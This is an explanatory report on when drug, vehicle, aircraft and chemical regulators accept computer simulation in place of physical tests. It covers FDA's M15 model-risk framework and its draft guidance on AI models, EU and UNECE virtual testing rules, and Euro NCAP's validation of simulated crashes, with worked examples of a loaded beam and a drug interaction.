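# When regulators accept simulation in place of physical tests, and what that means for AI-designed drugs, materials and parts

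## How products are cleared for use, and where simulation enters

Before a new drug, car, aircraft or industrial chemical reaches the public, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, and sometimes also that it works. Traditionally, that decision rests on physical tests, meaning any measurement on the real thing, such as a crash test, load test, laboratory assay, animal study or clinical trial. Regulators now also accept some in-silico evidence, which is the result of a computer model or simulation that a company offers to support a decision about a real product. Whether such a result can replace a physical test depends on the law that governs the product, the kind of model, and how well someone has checked the model against measurements. AI systems complicate this because they now propose molecules, materials and parts, usually by using a model to search many candidates, and the company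 may then want to offer a similar model as evidence that the chosen candidate is safe.

### Routes to market

Drugs take the most demanding route, approval before sale. In the United States a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the laboratory, animal and clinical data and approved the drug, and most other countries have a similar system. Trials in patients provide the main evidence, and models supplement them, for instance by estimating a dose for a group of patients whom the trials barely covered. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), the American edition of a guideline negotiated internationally by regulators and industry, defines model-informed drug development as the use of modeling and simulation to generate evidence, which can draw on clinical data, nonclinical data and prior knowledge. The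 guidance is not binding, and a company can propose another approach.

Cars in Europe need type approval, in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements (European Union, 2024). Testing organizations called technical services do the checking, and once a design is approved, the manufacturer can build as many copies as it likes. According to the German car industry's association, VDA, the older procedure mainly involved testing prototypes before approval, while the current one also obliges member states to make regular spot checks on approved models. If a manufacturer relies on virtual testing, an annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires it to give the technical service its data and the necessary software, or access to it. The manufacturer must also report any change to the simulation model that is likely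 to invalidate the earlier validation, and the authority may then require a new validation.

Aircraft also go through type approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers (EASA, 2026). A manufacturer could in principle show by tests alone that an airframe is strong enough, but this is rare because covering every critical condition would take too many test articles. Most applicants therefore combine tests with calculation, according to EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on the structures of large airplanes and the fullest account of the subject among this report's sources. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed the proposal as still in comment review in December 2025, more than five years after publication.

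For cars, the United States relies instead on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards, of which there are more than 60, and no agency approves it first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has bought and tested cars already on sale since 1968, according to its *OVSC Mission*. An apparent failure sets off an investigation that can end in a recall. The standards describe the agency's crash tests in detail, but manufacturers do not have to run them. In a notice of interpretation, NHTSA (2020) stated that a company may certify a car based on simulations or engineering analyses if it exercised reasonable care in concluding that the car would pass.

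Carmakers can use simulation without any prior review of the model, apparently because the car may still be physically crash-tested later. But some physical tests cannot be run on every car. One standard, for example, calls for a machine that turns the steering wheel in a prescribed way, which is impossible in a car without a steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify such a car. The 2020 notice withdrew that position, so a company acting in good faith may certify a vehicle on which the agency cannot run its own test procedure.

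In the United States, anyone who wants to make an industrial chemical that is not on the official inventory must file a premanufacture notice with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as its *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* explains. EPA requires the notice at least 90 days before manufacture, along with existing test data on health and environmental effects. Only existing data are required, so a company that has run no toxicity tests has none to submit. Although the process is called notification, nobody may start manufacture until EPA has made one of the five findings listed in its *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. If EPA finds that the substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If it finds the information insufficient, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits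 the chemical and may require tests. Volumes of up to 10,000 kilograms a year can qualify for an exemption after a review. Models help fill the gap where data are missing, and EPA's *Reviewing New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* lists "predictive tools and models" among the parts of the review. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought that Congress might renew the statute's fee provisions before the end of the year but would probably not change its substance.

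Consumer ratings are separate from regulation. Euro NCAP, the best-known European rating program, crashes new cars and awards them stars, but a car with no stars is still legal to sell. Manufacturers care about the stars because buyers do. Euro NCAP has also begun to count simulated crashes alongside real ones, so it offers useful evidence on how an outside body can check a company's model.

### Where a model's content comes from

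Some models consist of equations of physics or physiology. A finite-element model of a wing divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics across them. Similarly, a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model simulates how a drug moves through the body's organs.

Others are statistical fits. An analyst plots how strongly patients responded against how much drug was in their blood, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate the response at a dose between those in the trial. The curve need not describe any biology. It is based on the data and quickly becomes less reliable outside their range.

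Learned models are also fits, but they have so many adjustable parameters that nobody chooses the shape of the curve. One example is a neural network trained on thousands of measured compounds to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will damage the liver. A learned surrogate is a machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower simulation or an experiment. If it imitates a simulation, it reproduces that simulation's errors and adds its own.

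The categories overlap in practice, since most physiological models contain a few fitted numbers, but each has a typical problem. FDA names knowledge gaps for mechanistic models, selection bias for statistical pooling of past trials, and overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data) for machine learning. It allows all of them under one framework. EASA wrote its memorandum for finite-element and related methods, but expects many of the same considerations to apply to other kinds of analysis.

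### Checking a model: the case of a loaded beam

Take an aluminum bar one meter long, 50 millimeters wide and 20 millimeters thick. A clamp holds one end, and a load of 100 newtons (roughly ten kilograms) hangs from the other. Textbook theory gives the sag of the free end as

$$\delta = \frac{F L^3}{3 E I}, \qquad I = \frac{b h^3}{12}$$

where $F$ is the load, $L$ the length, $b$ the width, $h$ the thickness and $E$ the stiffness of the metal, about 70 gigapascals for aluminum. The answer is 14.3 millimeters.

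Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, which doesn't require testing a real bar. Finite-element software cuts the bar into elements and computes how each one deforms, instead of using the formula. An engineer can run it on this bar, compare the result with 14.3, then make the elements smaller and see whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts. EASA calls this code verification and expects it once for each version of the code, normally from the software's developer. Each analysis also needs its own check, called calculation verification, because a correct program can still give a bad answer on a badly chosen mesh of elements. For example, simple elements cannot follow the curve of a bending bar, so the simulated bar is too stiff and sags too little, an error that engineers call shear locking.

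Validation checks how closely the model's predictions match reality for the intended use. Suppose someone hangs up the weight and measures a sag of 15.6 millimeters, so the model's prediction was about 8 percent too low. EASA gives the commonly accepted margins as 5 percent either way for deformation and 10 percent for strain, the local stretching of the material, though it adds that these are not hard criteria. The model fails by that standard, but someone who only needs to know whether the bar will touch a shelf 30 millimeters below could still use it, which is why the definition includes the intended use. EASA also wants analysts to finish their prediction before they see the test result, so that they can't tweak it to match.

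After a miss like this, an engineer may be tempted to calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters to agree with known measurements. Lowering the stiffness of the metal from 70 to 64 gigapascals makes the prediction exactly 15.6 millimeters. But suppose the stiffness was right and the clamp was giving way slightly. If the bar is shortened to 25 centimeters, the adjusted model predicts a sag of 0.24 millimeters, while the real bar would sag 0.31, so the model is off by a fifth. The sag from the clamp falls with the square of the length and the sag from bending with the cube, so the clamp matters more in a short bar. EASA cautions against blind adjustment because it can leave a model that is "validated" against one set of data and invalid elsewhere. It is better to measure the clamp's flexibility and include it in the model. Either way, the model has been changed to agree with the 15.6 measurement,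 so validating it requires a new one.

Uncertainty is whatever is not known exactly about the prediction or the measurement. The sag depends on the cube of the thickness, so if the engineer knows the thickness to 1 percent, she knows the sag only to 3 percent. If the alloy's stiffness adds an independent uncertainty of 2 percent, the prediction becomes 14.3 plus or minus 0.5 millimeters. With a gauge accurate to 0.1 millimeters, the measured and predicted ranges do not overlap, which EASA regards as a reason for concern. Complete overlap would normally count as satisfactory, although EASA notes that both the prediction and the measurement could still be wrong. EASA distinguishes uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from error, which is a flaw that someone could recognize on inspection, so the soft clamp was an uncertainty until someone thought to check it.

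FDA also recommends verification and validation for medicines, and adds an applicability assessment, which checks that the data and model are adequate for each particular use. The terms mean nearly the same thing for medicines as for aircraft because both agencies drew on standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

### What the simulation is for

Suppose the bar has to survive forty different loads in service. An engineer can simulate all forty, find the worst, and test only that one. The physical test still determines whether the bar passes. EASA also wants applicants to use the result to check whether the simulation identified the right load.

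A simulation can also add to a test. The engineer loads the bar, measures the sag at the tip, and uses the model to work out stresses inside the metal where no gauge fits. Regulators have little reason to object, since this gives them more information than the test alone.

Simulation can also replace a test. The company sells a bar of a new length that nobody has loaded, and the only reason to believe it will hold is a calculation. In aviation, this is called certification by analysis, which means using calculation or simulation instead of a new test to show that an aircraft meets a rule. EASA finds the term somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing disappears, when the analysis is credible because of earlier tests and holds only within its limits. Aircraft seats are an established example. Under an American method that EASA cites, a simulated crash can support certification if,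 among other conditions, the predicted head-injury score is within 100 units of the score from a physical test. The *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) contain a similar scheme for helicopter flight tests, which starts from the individual paragraphs of the rules.

The subject here is simulation that replaces physical tests. The line between replacement and other uses of simulation is not perfectly sharp, since an aircraft maker that tests three load cases and computes thirty-seven has in a sense replaced thirty-seven tests. A workable criterion is whether the decision depends on a prediction that nobody will compare with a measurement of that product, in that condition, before release.

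### Who designed it, and what shows that it is safe

An AI-designed artifact is a molecule, material or part that an AI system proposed or selected, usually by using a model to evaluate many candidates. Artifacts designed with or without AI can be supported by either computational or physical evidence, although the phrase "AI-designed drug" tends to suggest that the evidence is computational too.

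| | Physical tests supply the evidence | A model supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People designed it | A blood-pressure tablet that chemists devised and physicians tried out in patients | A revised aircraft seat that its maker clears with a simulated crash |
| An AI system designed it | A molecule that a generative model proposed and that then goes through ordinary clinical trials | A solvent that a learned model picked from a million candidates, with its toxicity estimated from structure alone |

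Existing rules deal almost entirely with the evidence for a product, not with how it was found. The table that the FDA wants companies to fill in has rows for the question at issue, the model's role, the weight given to its result and the harm from a wrong decision, but none for how the company found the molecule. This omission matters little for the AI-proposed molecule in clinical trials, because patients respond to a compound the same way however it was found. The solvent is a harder case, because a model chose it for its good predicted properties and those predictions are all that anyone knows about it.

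## Context of use and model risk

The model of the loaded bar was about 8 percent off, an error too large for EASA's usual margin but small enough to show that the bar would clear a shelf. Drug regulators build this distinction into their procedure by judging whether a model is good enough for its context of use, meaning its stated role and scope in answering one particular question. A company that wants to use the model for a different question has to justify it again.

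### From medical devices to medicines

The approach comes from V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for assessing the credibility of computer models of medical devices. An engineer who follows it defines the question, then the context of use, and then the risk of relying on the model. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, applies the same concepts to AI, but says the standard was meant for physics-based models. FDA recognizes the standard for medical devices, and in November 2023 it issued its own guidance on simulation in device applications.

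The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) then adapted the scheme for medicines in M15, its guideline on model-informed drug development. ICH's regulatory members adopted M15 on January 29, 2026, and it took effect in the European Union on July 23, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). FDA announced the U.S. version in June.

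### The six elements of M15

A company fills in one table for each question it wants a model to help answer. The table begins with six elements. FDA expects the company to rate the last four as low, medium or high and justify each rating.

The question of interest comes first, and it can be broader than what the model predicts. A company might ask what dose people with failing kidneys should take, and use a model only to predict the drug's level in their blood. The context of use then describes the model, its role, the data behind it, and any other relevant evidence, such as a clinical trial or an animal experiment.

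Model influence is the weight the company intends to give the model's results relative to the other evidence. FDA generally regards the influence as high if the model's results are the only source for a decision. It may be medium or low if there is considerable evidence from other sources.

The consequence of a wrong decision is the harm it could cause, either because a drug injures patients or because it fails to work. The rating combines how severe that harm would be with how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.

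Model risk combines influence and consequence. The risk is low when both are low and high when both are high. If they differ, the more important of the two may determine the rating, and the company has to explain its choice. Model risk depends on the question the model is used to answer, so the same model can be low-risk for one question and high-risk for another.

Model impact is how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally require or expect. It is easy to confuse with influence, but a model that regulators routinely accept as the only evidence on some point has high influence and low impact there. Impact is not a factor in model risk. It is used in planning, where a high rating is a reason for the company and the regulator to talk early.

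None of these ratings covers how likely the model is to be wrong, because model risk determines how much work the company should do to find that out. M15 has no formula for this, but a rough one shows the logic:

$$\text{expected harm} \approx p \times w \times c$$

The expected harm from relying on a model is $p \times w \times c$, where $p$ is the chance that the model's prediction is badly off, $w$ is the chance that a bad prediction leads to a wrong decision, and $c$ is the harm from that decision. Influence corresponds roughly to $w$ and consequence to $c$. If $w$ is ten times larger, $p$ has to be ten times smaller to keep the expected harm the same. The company can lower $p$ by checking the model more thoroughly, or lower $w$ by collecting other evidence.

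### One PBPK model, two uses

Suppose a company sells a drug that patients take at 40 milligrams a day. An enzyme in the liver removes most of it. A common antifungal medicine blocks that enzyme, so people who take both end up with more of the drug in their blood. The company has a PBPK model of this, but a textbook formula gives the main result:

$$R = \frac{1}{\dfrac{f}{1 + I/K} + (1 - f)}$$

$R$ is the factor by which the patient's total exposure to the drug rises. $f$ is the share of the drug that the enzyme normally removes, and $I/K$ is the concentration of the blocking medicine divided by the concentration that would halve the enzyme's activity. If $I/K$ is 20 for the antifungal and $f$ is estimated at 0.8 from experiments on liver cells, then $R$ is 4.2, and 10 milligrams taken with the antifungal should act like 42 milligrams taken alone. But if the true value of $f$ is 0.9, $R$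 is 7.0 and the same dose should act like 70 milligrams.

In the first use, the company plans a trial in which healthy volunteers take both medicines, and it uses the model to choose the 10-milligram dose. Volunteers in an earlier study took single doses of 120 milligrams without harm, so even a twelvefold rise in exposure would stay within the range already tolerated. The earlier study also informs the choice of dose, so the model's influence is modest. Because the consequence of a mistake is also low, the model risk is low. The trial will also measure $R$.

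In the second use, the company skips the trial and asks FDA to approve a statement on the drug's label that patients on the antifungal should take 10 milligrams. The model's prediction is the only support, so its influence is high under the sole-source rule. Suppose that patients who took 60 milligrams a day for three months developed liver damage. If $f$ is 0.9, patients who follow the label will have more of the drug in their blood than the people who were harmed, and their doctors will not know, because nobody routinely measures it. The consequence is high, so the model risk is high as well. A later section covers approvals that have rested largely on drug models.

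A model that only picks a dose for a trial is not always low-risk. FDA recently proposed guidance on using quantitative systems pharmacology, which simulates a drug's effects on a network of biological processes, to help choose the first human dose. That dose will still be tested in a trial, but there are no earlier human data to limit the harm from a bad prediction. Companies have asked FDA for more clarity and more freedom to change the dose, according to *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

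### What the company has to show

In M15, FDA recommends that companies put more effort into evaluating a model when the model risk is higher. Verification covers the company's own code, the equations and the calculations. Reviewers should be able to see records of these checks, and the software should give reproducible results.

For validation and applicability, the company should justify the data it used, explain what it left out, and state its main assumptions and the alternatives to them. It should also test how much the result depends on each uncertain input. In the example, moving $f$ from 0.75 to 0.95 triples the predicted rise in exposure, from 3.5 to 10.5, so a reviewer would ask how well the company knows $f$.

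The company may answer that its model has matched dozens of measured blood-level curves from people who took the drug alone. Unfortunately, this doesn't help. The blood level of a drug taken alone depends on how fast the body removes it in total, not on which enzyme does the work, so a model with $f$ at 0.8 can fit those curves just as well as a model with 0.9. A trial with a weaker blocking medicine ($I/K$ of 2) would help a little:

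| Rise in exposure | Enzyme removes 80 percent | Enzyme removes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With a weaker blocker | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| With the antifungal | 4.2 | 7.0 |

A model that predicts 2.1 when the measurement is 2.5 would be 40 percent too low for the antifungal, even though 2.1 looks like a decent match. People born without a particular enzyme would make a much better check, because the formula gives them five times the normal exposure if $f$ is 0.8 and ten times if it is 0.9.

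M15 addresses this problem in two ways. Companies should prioritize the accuracy measures that relate to the question of interest, which here means measured interactions rather than curves for the drug alone. FDA also encourages external validation, a comparison with independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses. The label statement looks like one of them.

FDA also recommends that companies set their technical criteria in advance. For instance, a company might commit to predicting every measured interaction to within 25 percent. It would write this into an analysis plan before opening the data or running the analysis, and justify any later change. Under M15's definitions, a model's results count as evidence only once they have come through this assessment.

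### The draft guidance on AI models

FDA's 2025 draft applies the same ideas to AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* puts the agency's experience at more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The draft has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
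3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in that context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and every trial participant has so far been observed in a clinic for 24 hours. The company proposes using an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home after dosing. The model would be the only basis for that choice, so its influence is high. If it wrongly classified someone as low-risk, that person could have the reaction at home without proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

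In the other case, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. Wrong volumes can lead to medication errors, so FDA rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low. FDA rates the model risk as medium.

Step 4 has most of the detail. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for a full account of its design, training data and performance on test data, while for a low-risk model it may ask for very little. Companies must keep the test data separate from the data they used for development, and should explain how they did so, for example by testing on patients from a different trial. Like M15's table, the plan has no place to record how the company found the product, which matters if the company used the model to search for it, as a later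 section explains.

If the model is inadequate at step 7, the company can improve it, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, or give up on that use. It can also add other kinds of evidence, such as a physical test, which reduces the model's influence on the decision. The submission can then succeed even if the model has not improved.

The draft does not cover AI in drug discovery, so a company can use a learned model to choose one molecule out of millions without assessing the model's credibility under the seven steps. If the company later offers predictions from the same model as evidence that the molecule is safe, the draft applies. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI does cover discovery, because results from that stage can end up in an application for approval, as Henderson (2026) explained in *Regulating AI in drug discovery*. Like the draft, the reflection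 paper isn't binding.

FDA seems to have left the guidance in draft form through the fall of 2026. Its web page still called it a draft in the middle of the year, and so did *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (IntuitionLabs, 2026), a software vendor's explainer, after an update on October 22. Staff departures may partly explain the delay. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, and that Tala Fakhouri, the drug center's contact in the draft, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's work on AI. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Also in July, the drug center added another AI document to its plans, on software assurance in manufacturing and clinical studies (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions,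 and more*). A final version may also have a new title, since FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence."

### How much the ratings constrain a company

The most obvious weakness is that nobody has defined low, medium and high. In the vial example, high consequence and low influence make medium risk under FDA's draft, but under M15 a company or reviewer could give the consequence more weight and call the risk high. Two careful people could disagree by a full grade, and the grade determines how much validation the company has to do.

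Defenders of the scheme can reply that no single number would suit both a PBPK model and a neural network used to inspect vials. FDA says it deliberately kept its recommendations on model evaluation general to fit different methods. The numbers come later, in the technical criteria for each question, which FDA encourages companies to agree on with regulators beforehand. This is a good answer for accuracy targets but a less convincing one for the ratings, which come first and determine how strict those targets need to be.

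A second worry is that the company proposes its own ratings, and low ratings save it money. Its own team also concludes whether the model's results count as evidence. Influence is probably the easiest rating to understate, because a company can add weak supporting data and then claim that the model is only part of the evidence. M15 gives reviewers some grounds to object. It reserves lower ratings for cases with "considerable" evidence from other sources, and it describes that evidence as additional, which suggests that data used to build the model should not count again.

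FDA's main protection here is access to the data and code behind the model, which companies should submit or have available for review. A reviewer can then rerun the label prediction with $f$ at 0.9 to see how the result changes. Reviewers can also reject the proposed rating, and the AI draft allows either side to find that a model's credibility falls short. How well this works depends on whether the agency has enough skilled reviewers with the time to make these checks.

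Neither document binds companies, but they have reason to follow both, because ignoring the agency's stated views makes approval less likely. Lawyers on *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, said they look even to draft guidance for a sense of what FDA is thinking. Henderson found that companies were already using the seven steps as a template. The guidance does not bind FDA either. A reviewer may accept a model with less checking than M15 recommends, and M15 gives nobody outside the agency a right to insist on more.

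## Validation, shown by virtual crash tests

Under M15, drug companies propose their own accuracy targets. Crash simulations are much more alike than drug models, so a rule could in principle state how closely a simulation must match a physical crash before it can replace one. European vehicle law accepts some simulated tests without setting such a number, though Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety but doesn't approve them for sale, has published several.

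### Simulated tests in vehicle law

When a coach rolls over, its window pillars can fold and the roof can crush the people inside. *Regulation No 66* of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers the strength of the bodywork on single-deck coaches and similar buses. In the basic test, a laboratory stands a complete bus on a platform, blocks its suspension, and tilts it until it tips into a concrete-floored ditch 800 millimeters deep. The bus passes if no part of the structure enters the "residual space" around the seats.

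The manufacturer can choose from four other methods that count as equivalent. One is to bend individual pillars in a laboratory and calculate how the whole body would behave. The calculation has to stop if a pillar bends further than it did in the laboratory. Another, in Annex 9, is a computer simulation of the complete rollover. If the residual space stays clear in the simulation, the authority has to grant approval.

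Annex 9 sets no figure for how closely the simulated bus must match a real one, but it requires the manufacturer to choose assumptions that make the results conservative. This means that errors should make the bus look weaker than it is, which may cause a good bus to fail but shouldn't let a bad one pass. For example, the manufacturer must support its value for the friction between bus and ground with measurements, or show that the value errs on the safe side.

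Annex 9 does set a numerical limit on one source of error in the calculation. Simple finite elements can fold into an hourglass shape without resistance, so the software adds artificial forces to stop them. Those forces absorb energy that a real bus would have to absorb by bending. Such non-physical energy may not exceed 5 percent of the total at any time.

The technical service may ask for physical tests to check the model, but it does not have to. It can require a rollover test of a real bus if the simulation cannot account for a special feature, such as an air-conditioning unit on the roof.

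The European Union is stricter on this point. Under the virtual testing annex of its 2018 regulation, a manufacturer that wants to use a simulation must compare it with a physical test and give the approval authority a report proving that the results are comparable. But the annex does not define "comparable" with a number either. As adopted, it lists 19 subjects, most of which concern dimensions or simple loads, such as steps, mirrors, wheel guards and windshield wipers. *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods* (2022), the annex's text on a British legislation site, limits these to particular paragraphs. For door latches, it allows simulation of tensile strength tests and of resistance to acceleration. The list includes Regulation 66, on bus rollovers, but not the frontal and side crash tests with dummies. A rollover seems to be the most violent event that the annex lets a manufacturer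 simulate, and that simulation covers how far the pillars bend, not what happens to a person.

American law has no such list and requires no comparison, because manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA can crash-test them later. By contrast, an authority that approves a coach under Annex 9 may never see a physical rollover test.

### Euro NCAP's procedure

Euro NCAP uses simulation to predict what happens to the people in the car. In 2024 it started collecting simulated far-side impacts, in which the car is hit on the side away from the driver, who is thrown toward the middle. Since January 2026, simulated far-side and frontal crashes have counted toward a car's rating.

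To check the simulations, a laboratory mounts a stripped body shell on a sled, with real seats, belts, airbags and dashboard, and straps in one or two dummies. It then accelerates the sled to reproduce the crash pulse, the car's deceleration over time. The shell doesn't crumple, so a sled test covers the seats and restraints but not the crumple zone.

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), the carmaker first shows that its software model of each dummy behaves like the real dummy. It then simulates all the prescribed crashes and uploads the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. Euro NCAP's server checks the quality of the calculations. For example, artificial hourglass energy must stay below 10 percent of the peak internal energy. Analysts often add mass to a model to make crash software run faster, but they may not add more than 5 percent. These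 checks are designed for finite-element models, so some don't apply to learned surrogates, which have no hourglass energy to report and are discussed in a later section.

When the simulation data pass, Euro NCAP issues a reference number. The carmaker must put this number on the sled, visible in every video, as evidence that the prediction came before the sled test.

The carmaker may not alter its vehicle model during the procedure. The materials, airbags, belts, contact settings and software version stay the same in every simulated crash. The analyst can change only what distinguishes one crash from another, such as the dummy's position, the route of the belt and the crash pulse.

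Two of the crashes are then run on the sled, and Euro NCAP compares the results with the simulations. If they differ too much, the carmaker has to show that laboratory conditions differed from the simulated ones. Euro NCAP may then let it rerun those two simulations with the measured dummy position, seat deflection, belt position and pulse, and no other changes. In the example of the loaded bar, this would be like correcting the weight hung from the end while leaving the stiffness of the metal unchanged. If the model passes, Euro NCAP uses the simulated results to score the crashes that were not run on the sled.

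Euro NCAP validates a model by its predictions alone and does not need access to the model, so it cannot tell whether the model got the right answer for the wrong reason. An EU technical service can demand the software.

### Scoring the match

Each sensor in a dummy records a curve, such as the acceleration of the head during the crash. If engineers compared only the peaks, they would miss a simulated blow that has the right size but comes too early. Euro NCAP therefore uses ISO/TS 18571, an international technical specification for comparing these curves. Its method gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The score depends on whether the simulated curve stays close to the measured one and how well the two agree in timing, size and slope.

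Most of the sensors measure along three axes, which gives three scores. Euro NCAP combines them into one score for the sensor:

$$S = \sum_i w_i S_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_i}{P_x + P_y + P_z}$$

$S_i$ is the score on one axis and $P_i$ is the peak that the physical test measured on that axis. If the peaks are 40, 10 and 20 and the scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the sensor's score is (32 + 5 + 12) / 70, or 0.70. For the sensors that count, the score must be above 0.5.

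The weighting is sensible because a slight sideways wobble is hard to predict and matters little. But the weights depend only on the measured peaks. If the simulation predicted a sideways peak of 40 where the dummy recorded 10, the score on that axis might fall to zero, and the sensor would still score 0.63.

Euro NCAP also compares injury measures. It divides the simulated and measured values by the limit at which a car gets no points, and the two ratios must be within 30 percentage points of each other. It makes this comparison only where the measured value was at least half the limit.

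This tolerance is wider than the gap between full points and none for head injury. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) gives full points for a head injury criterion below 500 and none at 700 or above, and 30 percent of 700 is 210. A model could predict 495 for a crash in which the real dummy scored 700 and still pass. However, the criterion exaggerates errors because it rises with roughly the 2.5th power of acceleration, so an acceleration error of about 15 percent is enough to turn 700 into 495. The tolerance is tighter for the chest. For the smallest dummy at 35 kilometers per hour, it is about 10 millimeters of compression on a scale from 18 to 34.

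The same protocol has a much stricter rule for predictions of full-scale crash tests, which carmakers can also submit. Euro NCAP will use a prediction in the rating if it is close enough to the measurement. For the head injury criterion, it must be within about 17 of the measured value, rather than 210. A strict rule does little harm there, because Euro NCAP can use the measurement if it rejects the prediction. If it rejects a virtual test, however, it has no result for the crashes that were only simulated.

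### What the pilots found

*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, a paper by Klug, Ressi and colleagues presented in 2026, describes pilots of the frontal procedure. Two were European, one with a small combustion-engine SUV and one with a larger electric SUV. The China Automotive Technology and Research Centre ran three more, with two electric SUVs and an electric sedan.

The European pilots used the same five crashes that Euro NCAP now uses in its ratings. The dummies all come from the Hybrid III family and represent a small woman (5th percentile), an average man (50th percentile) and a large man (95th percentile).

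| Speed (km/h) | Driver | Front passenger | In a 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Average man | Large man | Sled test and simulation |
| 56 | Large man | Small woman | Sled test and simulation |
| 35 | Average man | Small woman | Simulation only |
| 35 | Small woman | Average man | Simulation only |
| 56 | Small woman | Large man | Simulation only |

In the pilots, laboratories ran all five crashes on the sled, so they could check whether a model that does well in the first two also does well in the other three. Euro NCAP has to assume that it does when it rates a car.

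It did for most sensors. The accelerometers scored above 0.6 everywhere except in the head and chest of the first pilot's passenger, where they scored above 0.5. Klug and colleagues judged the models' validity good and comparable across the crashes. The Chinese results were similar, though the simulations there used the crash pulse measured on the sled, which made the prediction somewhat easier.

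The injury measures were less reassuring. In the first pilot, the largest error in the head injury criterion was in the 56-kilometer-per-hour crash with a small woman driving, which is one of the crashes that a rating assesses only by simulation.

In all the pilots, the simulations matched the physical tests poorly for the lower legs. The sensor that measures how far the knee slides reached a score of 0.5 in only two configurations. For the lower tibia index, a measure of load on the shin, the first pilot's simulations predicted far more than the dummies measured. In the second pilot, the simulation drastically underpredicted the only measured value above half the limit. Because the errors went in both directions, no simple correction would fix them.

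Part of the problem was in the physical tests. When the laboratory repeated one crash in the first pilot, the large male driver's right lower tibia index varied widely, and only one of the tests went over half the limit. Feet and knees can strike the interior slightly differently each time. The researchers also suspected the calibration of the physical dummies and the simulated dummy and car, but they couldn't separate these causes. A simulation can hardly be expected to match a test more closely than repeated tests match each other, so Euro NCAP left the lower legs out of the virtual assessment.

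These pilots are decent but limited evidence. They covered five vehicles, and every crash was a straight frontal one on a sled. Euro NCAP and associations of carmakers and suppliers paid for them, and engineers from Jaguar Land Rover and Nissan were co-authors. One purpose of the pilots was to find thresholds that the industry could meet with reasonable effort, so it isn't surprising that most sensors meet the 0.5 threshold. That result doesn't show that 0.5 is close enough to protect anyone.

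### How much of a rating depends on simulation

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) has four stages, each worth 100 points, and a car generally needs 80 percent in a stage to qualify for five stars there. Only the crash protection stage includes points from simulation. Virtual frontal crashes are worth 5 of the 40 frontal points, and Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) bases 8 of the 35 side-impact points on simulated far-side crashes. Simulation therefore accounts for 13 of the stage's 100 points.

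Not all of these 13 points are at risk. Cars receive the 1.25 frontal points for the lower legs by default, unless a dummy exceeds the limit in a physical test. If a far-side simulation is missing or fails validation, the carmaker can still earn 4 of the 8 points from sled tests. A car that failed both frontal and far-side validation would therefore lose at most 9 points. Euro NCAP also denies five stars to any car with a body region rated red, but it exempts virtual tests from this rule. In the previous section's terms, the simulations have low influence on the rating, which may be why fairly loose thresholds are tolerable.

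### Crashes that the carmaker cannot prepare for

The ban on altering the model applies only once the procedure has started. The carmaker calibrates its model before that, and for frontal impacts it knows which two crashes the laboratory will run. It could run both on its own sled beforehand and adjust the model until the results match. The official comparison would then be like the case of the bar whose stiffness the engineer had lowered to 64 gigapascals. It would confirm the adjustment but show little about the three crashes that nobody runs physically.

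A hidden validation case is a physical test condition that the model's owner does not know in advance. Euro NCAP began selecting these cases at random for far-side impacts in 2026. Klug and colleagues wrote that this is meant to make the procedure more trustworthy and to avoid "sub-optimisation" of the models. They expect the frontal tests to follow by 2029.

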